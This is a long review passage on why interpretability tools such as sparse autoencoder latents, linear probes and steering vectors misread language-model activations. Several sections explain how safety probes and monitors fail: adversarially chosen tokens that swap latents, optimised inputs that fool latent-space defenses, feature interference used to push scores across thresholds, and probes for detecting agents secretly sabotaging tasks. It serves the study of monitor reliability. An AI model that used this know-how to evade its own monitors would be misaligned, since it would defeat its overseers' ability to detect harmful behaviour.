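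Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, provide direct evidence that the set of active latents is a poor guide to meaning. They added up to five compatible adjectives to a noun and looked at the latents active on the noun. The noun kept its basic meaning, as "shovel" does in "yellow shovel", but the adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of its latents. Most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had scores close to zero on the noun, which suggests that they had faded rather than been actively suppressed. Overlap between active sets also matched human categories less well than the cosine similarity of raw activations. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a text's meaning has changed, or that the model has treated it differently.

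Tools that combine many latents are more stable than the sets of latents themselves. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) tested probes trained on SAE latents to recognise harmful prompts, by adding irrelevant context, changing the format or making small edits. The chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one stayed above 90 per cent under every kind of change. But 4.2 to 9.5 per cent of the decisions changed, which would be a lot for a monitor with heavy traffic. About 20 latents per prompt accounted for much of the damage, and restoring their original values corrected roughly 72 per cent of the errors.

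The same researchers tested 27 SAEs on 1,000 prompts. In all 27, new context and formatting changed the latents more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. Tests that change one token may therefore understate how much an ordinary user can change the latents by accident.

Other studies of rewording found more stability:

- In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), most latents responded reliably to new text resembling the text that normally activates them. Of 1,347 latents that were easy to interpret, however, 82 responded at most half the time.
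- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) examines attribution graphs, which trace how latents contribute to an answer. Across five phrasings of the same question, the latents kept very similar activation patterns, with stability scores above 0.90.
- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes graphs that differed from prompt to prompt at the edges but had a core of latents in common.

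None of these cases used an input chosen to disrupt the explanation. They fit the synonym control, in which a group of strong latents stays stable while weaker ones appear and disappear. An attacker who can choose any token can also change the strong ones. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, only two of the five strongest latents remained in the top five after the change.

Reading only the last token probably also exaggerates the effect. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so changing a token does not affect earlier readings. If the changed token is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, about half the readings stay the same on average, and a monitor that checked every token would include them. The model also uses the final activation to predict its next word, and an odd word earlier in the sentence may alter that prediction.

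The problem also occurs at tokens before the last one. In a small case study, Li and colleagues measured latents with clear published labels at the words that normally activate them most. One latent responds to verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence switched it off at the unchanged word "hurled". They show only a handful of cases, all successful attacks, so they do not establish how often this happens.

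### Replacing latents and flooding the code

Li and colleagues demonstrated that an edit can replace most of a code's latents with others. These results don't show that one token can activate an unusually large number of latents. The overlap measure compares two sets of the same size, so it would miss any rise in L0. The TopK SAEs used with Llama 3 8B could not have shown a rise either.

The researchers consistently failed at one task, switching on the latents with the lowest scores for a given text. They suspect that many of these were dead latents, which no input activates. Others may have directions that point away from anything the text could plausibly produce. Under either explanation, an attacker could not activate some of the dictionary's latents.

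Latents already known to respond to some other text were much easier to activate. An attacker may therefore be able to activate any of thousands of latents, one at a time. No one has yet tested how many a single text can activate together.

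## What happens when familiar features appear in new combinations?

Interpretability tools can give wrong readings even when every feature in the input is familiar. Some features usually occur together in the examples used to train a tool, and the tool may misread them when they appear in other combinations. Researchers call this a compositional shift. For instance, a probe for medical advice might be trained on formal articles and then applied to the same advice in a limerick. An attacker can cause such a shift on purpose, but original writing can also cause one without any intent to mislead the tool.

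### Three features in a plane

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions. Two features are on at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), while the pair (1, 3) appears only in the test data. A probe has to detect whether feature 1 is stronger than ½.

Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others:

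f₁ = (2, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To be right on every (1, 2) input, the probe must ignore feature 2, so its weight vector has to be at right angles to f₂. In a plane, that fixes the vector except for its length and sign. Scaling it so that feature 1 reads at its true strength gives w = (½, √3/6). That leaves no freedom to choose how the probe reacts to feature 3, and w · f₃ turns out to be −½. The reading is therefore

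w · h = a₁ − ½a₃.

This is exactly right for the pair (1, 2). For (2, 3), the reading is never above zero, so the probe correctly classifies feature 1 as not above ½. But in the new pair (1, 3), feature 3 lowers the reading. If both features are on at 0.8, the reading is 0.4 and the probe misses feature 1.

The probe makes this mistake whenever a₁ lies between ½ and ½ + ½a₃. If all strengths are equally likely, that covers a quarter of the (1, 3) inputs, so accuracy drops from 100 to 75 per cent, which matches the general formula that Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive. All the errors are misses, and the probe fails to detect half of the inputs in which feature 1 is above the threshold. That would be a serious fault in a safety monitor.

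Adding the missing pair to the training data would not fix this. In terms of the three strengths, the correct boundary is the plane a₁ = ½. In the two-dimensional activation space, the boundary for the pair (1, 2) starts at ½f₁ and runs parallel to f₂, while the boundary for (1, 3) starts at the same point and runs parallel to f₃. Together they form a V, and no straight line can follow both arms. The activation still contains the answer, because each pair occupies its own sector of the activation space, so a decoder could identify which pair is on and then apply the matching boundary. This is a small example of the distinction Garg and colleagues draw between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly.

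With three perpendicular directions, a correct probe would exist, but training might not find it. The two training pairs only require the probe's weight on feature 3 to be at most ½, so a large negative weight would fit them perfectly. Gaps in the training data can therefore lead to a wrong probe even without superposition, but superposition here rules out the correct probe altogether.

### When companions count as evidence

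Barin-Pacela and colleagues also point out that a probe for feature 1 could score well by tracking feature 2 or something correlated with it, since feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in training. The three-feature example is too small to show this shortcut properly, because feature 2 is on in every training input and so can't help predict feature 1.

The shortcut is available in the larger experiments. In their training data, the features active alongside feature 1 always come from the first half of the feature list. When feature 1 is off, the active features can come from the whole list. A probe can therefore treat features from the first half as evidence for feature 1 and those from the second half as evidence against it. In the test, feature 1 occurs only with features from the second half, so a probe using this shortcut always counts them as evidence against feature 1 when it is present.

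An SAE latent can also absorb part of a feature that tends to occur with the one it represents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. In one test, an SAE had a single latent for two perpendicular features. The second feature was active in a fifth of the cases where the first was, and never without it. The latent learned a direction containing about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, because this mixture lowered the reconstruction error. If the second feature appeared alone, the latent would activate weakly, falsely indicating the first. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent's direction contained a negative amount of the second, so its activation would be too low on an input containing both.

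In the toy tests where the features were only correlated, an SAE with enough latents learned the right directions. Real SAEs probably have too few latents for this. Chanin and colleagues found that the mixing of features became much weaker in larger SAEs for Gemma 2 2B but was still present at 65,536 latents.

Two features that never occur apart are a harder case, since no amount of such data can separate them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which SAEs trained separately on the same data will learn nearly the same dictionary and codes. One condition is that no two dictionary entries always occur together. The paper also relaxes the restricted isometry condition, requiring it only for sets of latents that occur in the data. This makes the condition practical to check, but the resulting guarantee covers only inputs from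 the same distribution.

### Solving for each input

Sparse coding avoids a fixed encoder. Given an activation h and a dictionary D, it searches for the code z that minimises

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds a cost in proportion to the size of each entry, which pushes weak entries to zero. A standard method starts with every entry at zero and repeats two steps:

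1. Move z a short way in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.
2. Shrink every entry by a fixed amount, setting it to zero if it is already smaller than that.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use FISTA, a faster version that carries some momentum from one round to the next.

Suppose two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.6, and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. Their dot products with the activation are 1 and 0.6, so both features appear active. With a step size of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the first round of the basic method gives the code (0.45, 0.25). As the first entry grows, it accounts for more of the activation, leaving less for the second to account for. After ten rounds the code is about (0.88, 0), and it settles at (0.9, 0). The method removes the false second feature, but the penalty lowers the first feature's estimated strength from its true value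 of 1 to 0.9.

An SAE computes all its scores in a single pass, so it can't lower one score because another latent has already explained the same part of the activation. The resulting loss of accuracy, compared with the best available code for the same activation and dictionary, is called the amortisation gap. (Amortising here means doing the work of solving the problem once, during training, instead of for every input.) *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to produce an optimal code every time.

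O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when there are more features than dimensions, an ordinary SAE encoder isn't flexible enough to recover every combination of up to k features exactly, for any k of at least two. In the plane, for example, the encoder's row for feature 1 must be (½, √3/6) to read that feature exactly in the pair (1, 2), but (½, −√3/6) to read it exactly in (1, 3). The theorem concerns all sparse combinations at once, so an SAE may still do well on the ones that are common in its training data.

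### From 50 to 10,000 features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 features, ten of them on at a time. They gave the features random directions and set the number of dimensions using a compressed-sensing formula, which gives 47 dimensions for 100 features. In each test, the task was to determine whether feature 1 was above ½ in combinations left out of the training data.

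Sparse coding with the true dictionary was right about 97 per cent of the time at every size, so new combinations are readable in principle. The paper gives two different figures for the correlation between the strengths this method recovered for all the features and the true values, at least 0.95 in one place and at least 0.83 in another, so the 97 per cent is safer to quote.

Nobody has the true dictionary of a real model, so the results for learned dictionaries matter more. Sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the data reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe, but only when there were few enough features for dictionary learning to work. The paper puts that limit at 500 features in one passage and 1,000 in another. With 10,000 features, the correlation between recovered and true strengths fell to about 0.3, and sparse coding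 did worse than the probe. It did about as badly on familiar combinations, so the new combinations did not cause the failure.

The SAEs mostly had correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, and a classifier trained on their codes did not consistently outperform one trained on the raw activations. More data helped the SAEs little. With 100 features, the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 training examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse. Sparse coding, by comparison, improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 when the number of examples rose from 100 to 1,000.

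Testing a linear probe on only one property can make it look better than it is. The researchers fitted a linear reading for every feature, and at the largest sizes the average correlation with the true strengths fell to 0.07. Yet the best single reading still ranked an input with feature 1 above ½ ahead of one without it about 93 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only that property would not discover that most of the other features had become unreadable.

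New combinations were harder to read when more features were active at once. As the number active rose, out of 1,000 in total, both the SAEs and sparse coding with a learned dictionary moved towards chance on the same ranking test. The linear reading fell from 97 to 88 per cent, while sparse coding with the true dictionary stayed close to perfect. Activating many features in an unusual combination could therefore cause more trouble than either change alone.

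### Blaming the dictionary or the encoder

An SAE could fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong entries. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced the encoder with sparse coding. The correlation was between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either method, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary. This suggests that the dictionary was the main problem, since otherwise replacing the encoder should have improved recovery sharply. Changing the penalty λ made only a modest difference. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs.

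Strictly defined, an amortisation gap is the difference between two codes for the same dictionary. The paper often uses the term for the whole difference between SAEs and sparse coding, most of which doesn't fit that definition.

The dictionaries failed because their entries pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.2 to 0.35, both for the SAEs and for classical dictionary learning. The compressed-sensing formula gives about 125 dimensions for that many features. In that space, the closest of 5,000 random directions to a true direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.33, so the dictionaries had apparently learned almost nothing. When ten features were active, the ReLU SAEs had about 120 active latents, of which about one was correct.

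TopK did much better on small problems, with an average similarity of 0.93 for 100 features. The paper is inconsistent about whether this advantage holds for larger problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also found that TopK did better in a test with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, though all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. They found almost exclusively the most common features, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a rare one.

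The swap test doesn't rule out the encoder as a source of error, though. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units in the three-feature example, it recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly but assigned every (1, 3) input to one of the pairs it had seen in training. The dictionary was presumably good in that case, so the encoder must have caused the errors. In the appendix, they also report that replacing the encoder helped most on new combinations. A bad dictionary may hide the encoder's errors, which would become the main problem once dictionaries improved.

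Searching more thoroughly for the sparse code can also make an SAE worse at recovering the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. A design that selects latents one at a time reconstructed the activations best but was poor at recovering the true features. As the feature directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse, probably because a flexible encoder can use the overlaps to rebuild an activation from the wrong features.

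Linear probes achieved an average F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as a perfect score) of 0.97 on the same benchmark's most common features, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. This is consistent with the results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, because the benchmark draws its training and test combinations in the same way. Probes can cope with heavy superposition as long as features occur together in the same patterns as in training.

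### Evidence from trained models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on text-classification tasks, using activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy was 95.79 per cent for sparse coding, 95.62 for a linear probe and 94.63 for an SAE. These tasks did not hold out any combinations of features, so they don't test the paper's main claim. Sparse coding and the probe nearly tied, as we would expect for familiar pairs from the three-feature example.

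The result is also only weak evidence that either dictionary is right. On the same model, Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their SAEs at or near random values, and these SAEs scored 0.69 on a similar classification test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tests new combinations in trained models by fitting linear probes to a tenth of the possible combinations of concepts such as shape, size, colour and position, then testing them on unseen combinations. The probes did better on models whose activations were closer to a simple sum of one contribution per concept. This fits the idea that a probe transfers well when other concepts don't interfere with its reading. But the image collections vary only a few concepts, and with a tenth of all combinations to learn from, most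 concept values probably appeared with many different values of the other concepts. Withholding half of the features that could appear with a given feature is a much harder test.

The closest evidence for language models concerns a change of domain. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that showed whether a question was answerable. They selected the best latents using 2,000 reading-comprehension questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage supplied. On new questions of the same kind, the best latents were right about 80 per cent of the time and a linear probe about 90 per cent.

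They then tested the same latents and probe on other material. Both did well on equations, which were unanswerable when a variable had no given value. A few latents matched the probe on another set of reading questions. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions, while the probe did badly on questions about whether the model would know a celebrity's age. Rewording the instructions around the original questions made little difference to either, so simple sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the failures.

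The study can't show how much of this comes from new combinations, because an equation and an encyclopaedia passage differ in which features are present as well as in how they combine. The model may also have no single feature for answerability, but separate ones for an undefined variable, an unfamiliar name and a missing fact. A latent for one of these would then be detecting its feature correctly, and the "answerability" label would be wrong.

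When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each dataset directly, they found a latent for it that was right more than 80 per cent of the time. At the earlier of the two layers they studied, their search on reading-comprehension questions had missed the latents that worked for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on the original questions but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. A developer with data from only one domain would have had no reliable way to tell which latents would work in others.

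## When do probes on language models give wrong readings?

Most known failures of probes on language models occur when a text differs from the probe's training data in a way that has little to do with the property of interest, such as phrasing or length, and these differences can arise without an attacker.

### How a probe gets its direction

Training a probe starts with two sets of texts, one with the property and one without it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) use a common method to build these sets for deception. They place each of 306 true statements in a model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The reply stops five words before the end of the statement, so both versions contain the same words and could still turn out true or false. The probe learns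 only from the activations on those words, because the instruction would reveal which set the text belongs to.

The simplest direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Logistic regression instead adjusts w and an offset c to minimise the total of −log p over the examples with the property and −log(1 − p) over the others, where

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)  and  s = w · h + c.

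Both methods can pick up anything that differs between the two sets. If activations are weighted sums of features, the difference of means is

w = Σ (āⱼ⁺ − āⱼ⁻) fⱼ, summed over every feature j,

where āⱼ⁺ and āⱼ⁻ are the feature's average strengths in the two sets. Suppose that all the harmful prompts in the training data are questions, but only a tenth of the harmless ones are. Let the feature for a harmful topic have strength 1 and the feature for a question strength 2, in perpendicular directions. Then w contains 1 part harmful topic and 1.8 parts question. Harmful questions score 4.6 and harmless prompts average 0.36, so a threshold halfway between, at about 2.5, classifies 95 per cent of the training data correctly if the sets are equal in size. But a harmful request phrased as an instruction scores only 1, and a harmless question scores 3.6, so the probe gets both wrong.

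Logistic regression could avoid this mistake because the training data includes a few harmless questions, which show that phrasing alone doesn't determine whether a prompt is harmful. Without them, topic would fit the training labels no better than phrasing.

### Combining tokens and layers

A text produces an activation for every token at every layer, and the developer has to turn them all into one score. Many probes read only the last token, since by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Others average the scores of all tokens or take the highest. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token:

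s = Σ αₜ (v · hₜ), with αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σ exp(q · hⱼ).

Training fits both q, which sets the weights, and v, which scores the tokens. Developers can combine layers by training one probe per layer and averaging the scores, or by feeding several layers into a single larger probe. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer and pooling method depended on the behaviour and the data.

### Why recall at a fixed false-positive rate matters

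Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But a monitor needs a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The more useful measure is therefore recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent, where recall is the share of real cases that the probe catches.

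A probe can have a high AUC and still detect no harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate. If 2 per cent of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 98 per cent score below them all, the AUC is 0.98, but recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate is zero.

A probe's recall at a given threshold cannot be inferred from its AUC. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of whether AI agents report their work honestly, the probe for false reports had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (19 per cent) when its threshold flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns. It caught 21 when the threshold flagged 2 per cent and all 37 at 5 per cent. The sample is small, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts of Gemini's work.

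Ordinary typos can produce the same gap. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise malicious prompts, then added about three typing errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end. The AUC of a last-token probe barely moved, from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. A typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, and the effect fell below 15 per cent of its original size within about ten tokens. The last-token probe lost recall because it read the activation so close to the errors.

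The table shows how many percentage points of recall each type of probe lost. In the second test, the researchers put a typo in every second word.

| Tokens the probe reads | Few typos, mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of all, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
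| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging across tokens dilutes the effect of a few damaged ones, but it can't avoid the damage when half the words contain errors. Attention and maximum pooling can give damaged tokens less influence. A more powerful classifier on the last token alone lost 12.5 points, no better than the linear one, so which tokens a probe reads seems to matter more here than how complex it is.

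### Probes that learn the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found failures much like the one in the example of harmful questions. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 99.5 per cent of new prompts from the same two datasets, but it classified only 29 per cent of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, as harmful. A probe on the larger Gemma 3 27B, trained on a different harmful dataset, classified none of the HarmBench prompts as harmful.

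The researchers tested what the probes had learned by keeping the form of harmful prompts but making the content innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. Individual words also misled the probes, which flagged as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

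Each probe was trained on only two datasets, each with its own style, which made this outcome likely. The experiments show that probes can reach near-perfect test accuracy from phrasing alone, but not that they must rely on it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to study probes that classify prompts as malicious or harmless, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The AUC for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could often get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents 96.6 per cent of the time.

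Fomin also looked for latents whose usefulness depended on one dataset. For each latent j, he compared its weight wⱼ in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A value near 1 means that the latent matters about as much whichever dataset is left out, while a low or negative value means it is a shortcut. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most influential latents were shortcuts. David and Fomin (2026) note in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the earlier analysis did not find that these shortcuts caused the drop in AUC. Standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not eliminate the drop. Some of the unseen attacks may be too different from the ones in the training data.

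The problem looks worse when measured by recall. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, their last-token probe had an average recall of 38.9 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, before they added typos. The average is for datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts.

### Do SAE latents make better probes?

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) correspond to meaningful features, a probe built from a few of them might be less prone to shortcuts and need less data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

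In one study, researchers imagined a developer who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of training data, this developer would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and would do slightly worse on test data, on average, than if SAE probes had not been an option. Having SAE probes available also gave no consistent advantage when training sets were small, with as few as two examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the training set.

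Validation data are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test data have shifted, so the researchers directly compared an SAE probe with logistic regression on raw activations under those conditions. The SAE probe did worse on average, both when they flipped up to half of the training labels and on eight tasks with changes such as translated text or altered names. Fomin also found that a classifier using SAE latents did worse on unseen datasets, with an AUC of 0.838 compared with 0.912 for raw activations.

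One shifted task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, where it did not respond to the phrase. Its published description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would fail in French. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the SAE probe's AUC on this task by only 0.02, so most of the failure came from a latent that seemed relevant.

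Latents could also reveal shortcuts. In a task to distinguish AI-written from human text, a latent for punctuation had an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. A logistic regression probe had also learned to respond to punctuation, which the researchers could see by checking which tokens in other text gave it the highest scores.

Comparing SAE probes with probes on raw activations can be misleading if only the SAE probes read every token. In that setup, SAE probes beat last-token probes on raw activations in 19.6 per cent of tasks. The figure was 8.7 per cent when the raw-activation probes could also read every token, through attention, and 2.2 per cent when both kinds of probe read only the last token.

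SAE latents did help on one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a vote among three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent matched the corrected labels better than logistic regression did, though the two were about equally accurate overall.

### Can one probe detect deception?

A probe trained to detect one form of deception may fail on another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on ten other datasets. On one where models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, meaning that in most comparisons between an honest and a deceptive answer, it gave the honest one the higher deception score.

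The activations nevertheless contained enough information to separate the two groups, because probes trained directly on each dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The difficulty was finding a direction that worked across datasets. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the facts in the replies. Choosing the best single probe raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.721, and choosing a specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each specialised probe after seeing its test results.

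*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) suggests that the training data can contain a good direction even when ordinary training misses it. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations nearly matched probes trained on the new datasets. But those components were chosen using labelled examples from the new datasets, which a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception wouldn't have.

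Perfect transfer to new topics can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography also detected every lie about science and history. But all the lies followed a similar answer template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for general probes in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them containing falsehoods, and trained probes that combined six layers. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text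 of the agent's actions. Results kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

The advantage was larger at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On the largest Qwen model the researchers tested, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor did. But they set each threshold using the same harmless steps on which they tested it, so a monitor could raise more false alarms in deployment, where they also warn that false positives may be a problem. The probes detect statements that the model represents as false, so they can't catch a falsehood that it represents as true.

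### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues describe how prompt length affected Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts filled out with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
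|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails when a harmful request is a small part of a long prompt. Suppose the request's 100 tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.999 in one of 900,000, almost the same as if the request were absent.

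Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 200-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.02 per cent of the time. For a 900,000-token prompt, the rate is 59 per cent.

For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage still stands out, while one odd token has less effect. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The chosen probe still missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted to classify the same conversations.

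In one test, a probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain 8 per cent. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### One direction, many activations

A linear probe measures activations along one fixed direction, w, so it doesn't detect changes perpendicular to w, though the model's later layers can respond to them. Two activations can therefore lead to the same behaviour but have very different scores, as the deception datasets suggest. A probe can also predict a property that the model doesn't use in its computation, as Shi and colleagues point out.

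Interference between features can also cause errors. An attacker could choose an input that activates many features whose contributions to the probe's score have the same sign. If twelve such features are active on one token and each adds 0.05, they raise the score by 0.6, which crosses a threshold of 0.5 even when the target feature is absent. If each subtracts 0.05 instead, the score when the target feature is present falls from 1 to 0.4, and the probe misses it.

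The effect of this error depends on how the probe pools token scores. If it averages over 100 tokens, twelve such features on a single token shift the result by only 0.006. If it takes the maximum, one crowded token is enough to cause a false alarm, but the probe misses the property only if interference lowers the score of every token that would otherwise reveal it.

Nobody seems to have activated a chosen set of features in a language model and recorded how a safety probe's score changes. The closest measurements are in *Signal in the Noise* (2025), which examines interference between pairs of SAE features in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Only a small number of features interfered strongly with others. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how a large number of weak overlaps combine in a probe's score. There is also no evidence that interference caused the failures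 on unfamiliar text, and phrasing and dilution explain many of them well enough.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) showed that attackers could optimise inputs to make probes, SAE-based monitors and outlier detectors give low readings while leaving harmful behaviour largely intact. On a harder task, these attacks reduced performance somewhat.

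Probes do much better against ordinary jailbreaks, which weren't written to fool a probe. Bailey and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B without any jailbreaks in the training data, then tested them on jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model. For the median type of jailbreak, logistic regression caught over 90 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Probes that read the model's reply did better than those that read only the prompt, and difference-of-means probes did worst. Probe design mattered even more in Kramár and colleagues' tests on existing jailbreaks, where their chosen probe missed 2.4 per cent and the one that averaged linear scores missed 70.5 per cent.

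## When do steering vectors fail?

A steering vector pushes a model's activations in one fixed direction, whatever the prompt. In the multiple-choice tests that researchers use most, steering shifts behaviour the intended way on average but the wrong way on about a third of inputs. Strong steering also damages unrelated abilities, and it can weaken a model's refusals even when the vector has nothing to do with safety.

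### Building and applying the vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a popular method called contrastive activation addition. Each training example is a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. The researchers append each answer letter in turn, record the activation at that letter, and average the differences over all the examples:

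v = average of [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, other answer)]

They randomise which letter goes with the behaviour, so that v doesn't simply encode "A" versus "B". They steer the model by adding αv at one layer, with α setting the strength.

Like a difference-of-means probe, v includes every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets of answers. A developer who wants a single feature can use one column of an SAE's decoder instead. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes choosing the column either by comparing how active each latent is on contrasting texts or by searching automatically written descriptions of the latents.

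### Side effects and large α

The steering vector αv acts like one very strong feature that interferes with all the others, because it shifts each feature's reading by α times the dot product of v with that feature's probe.

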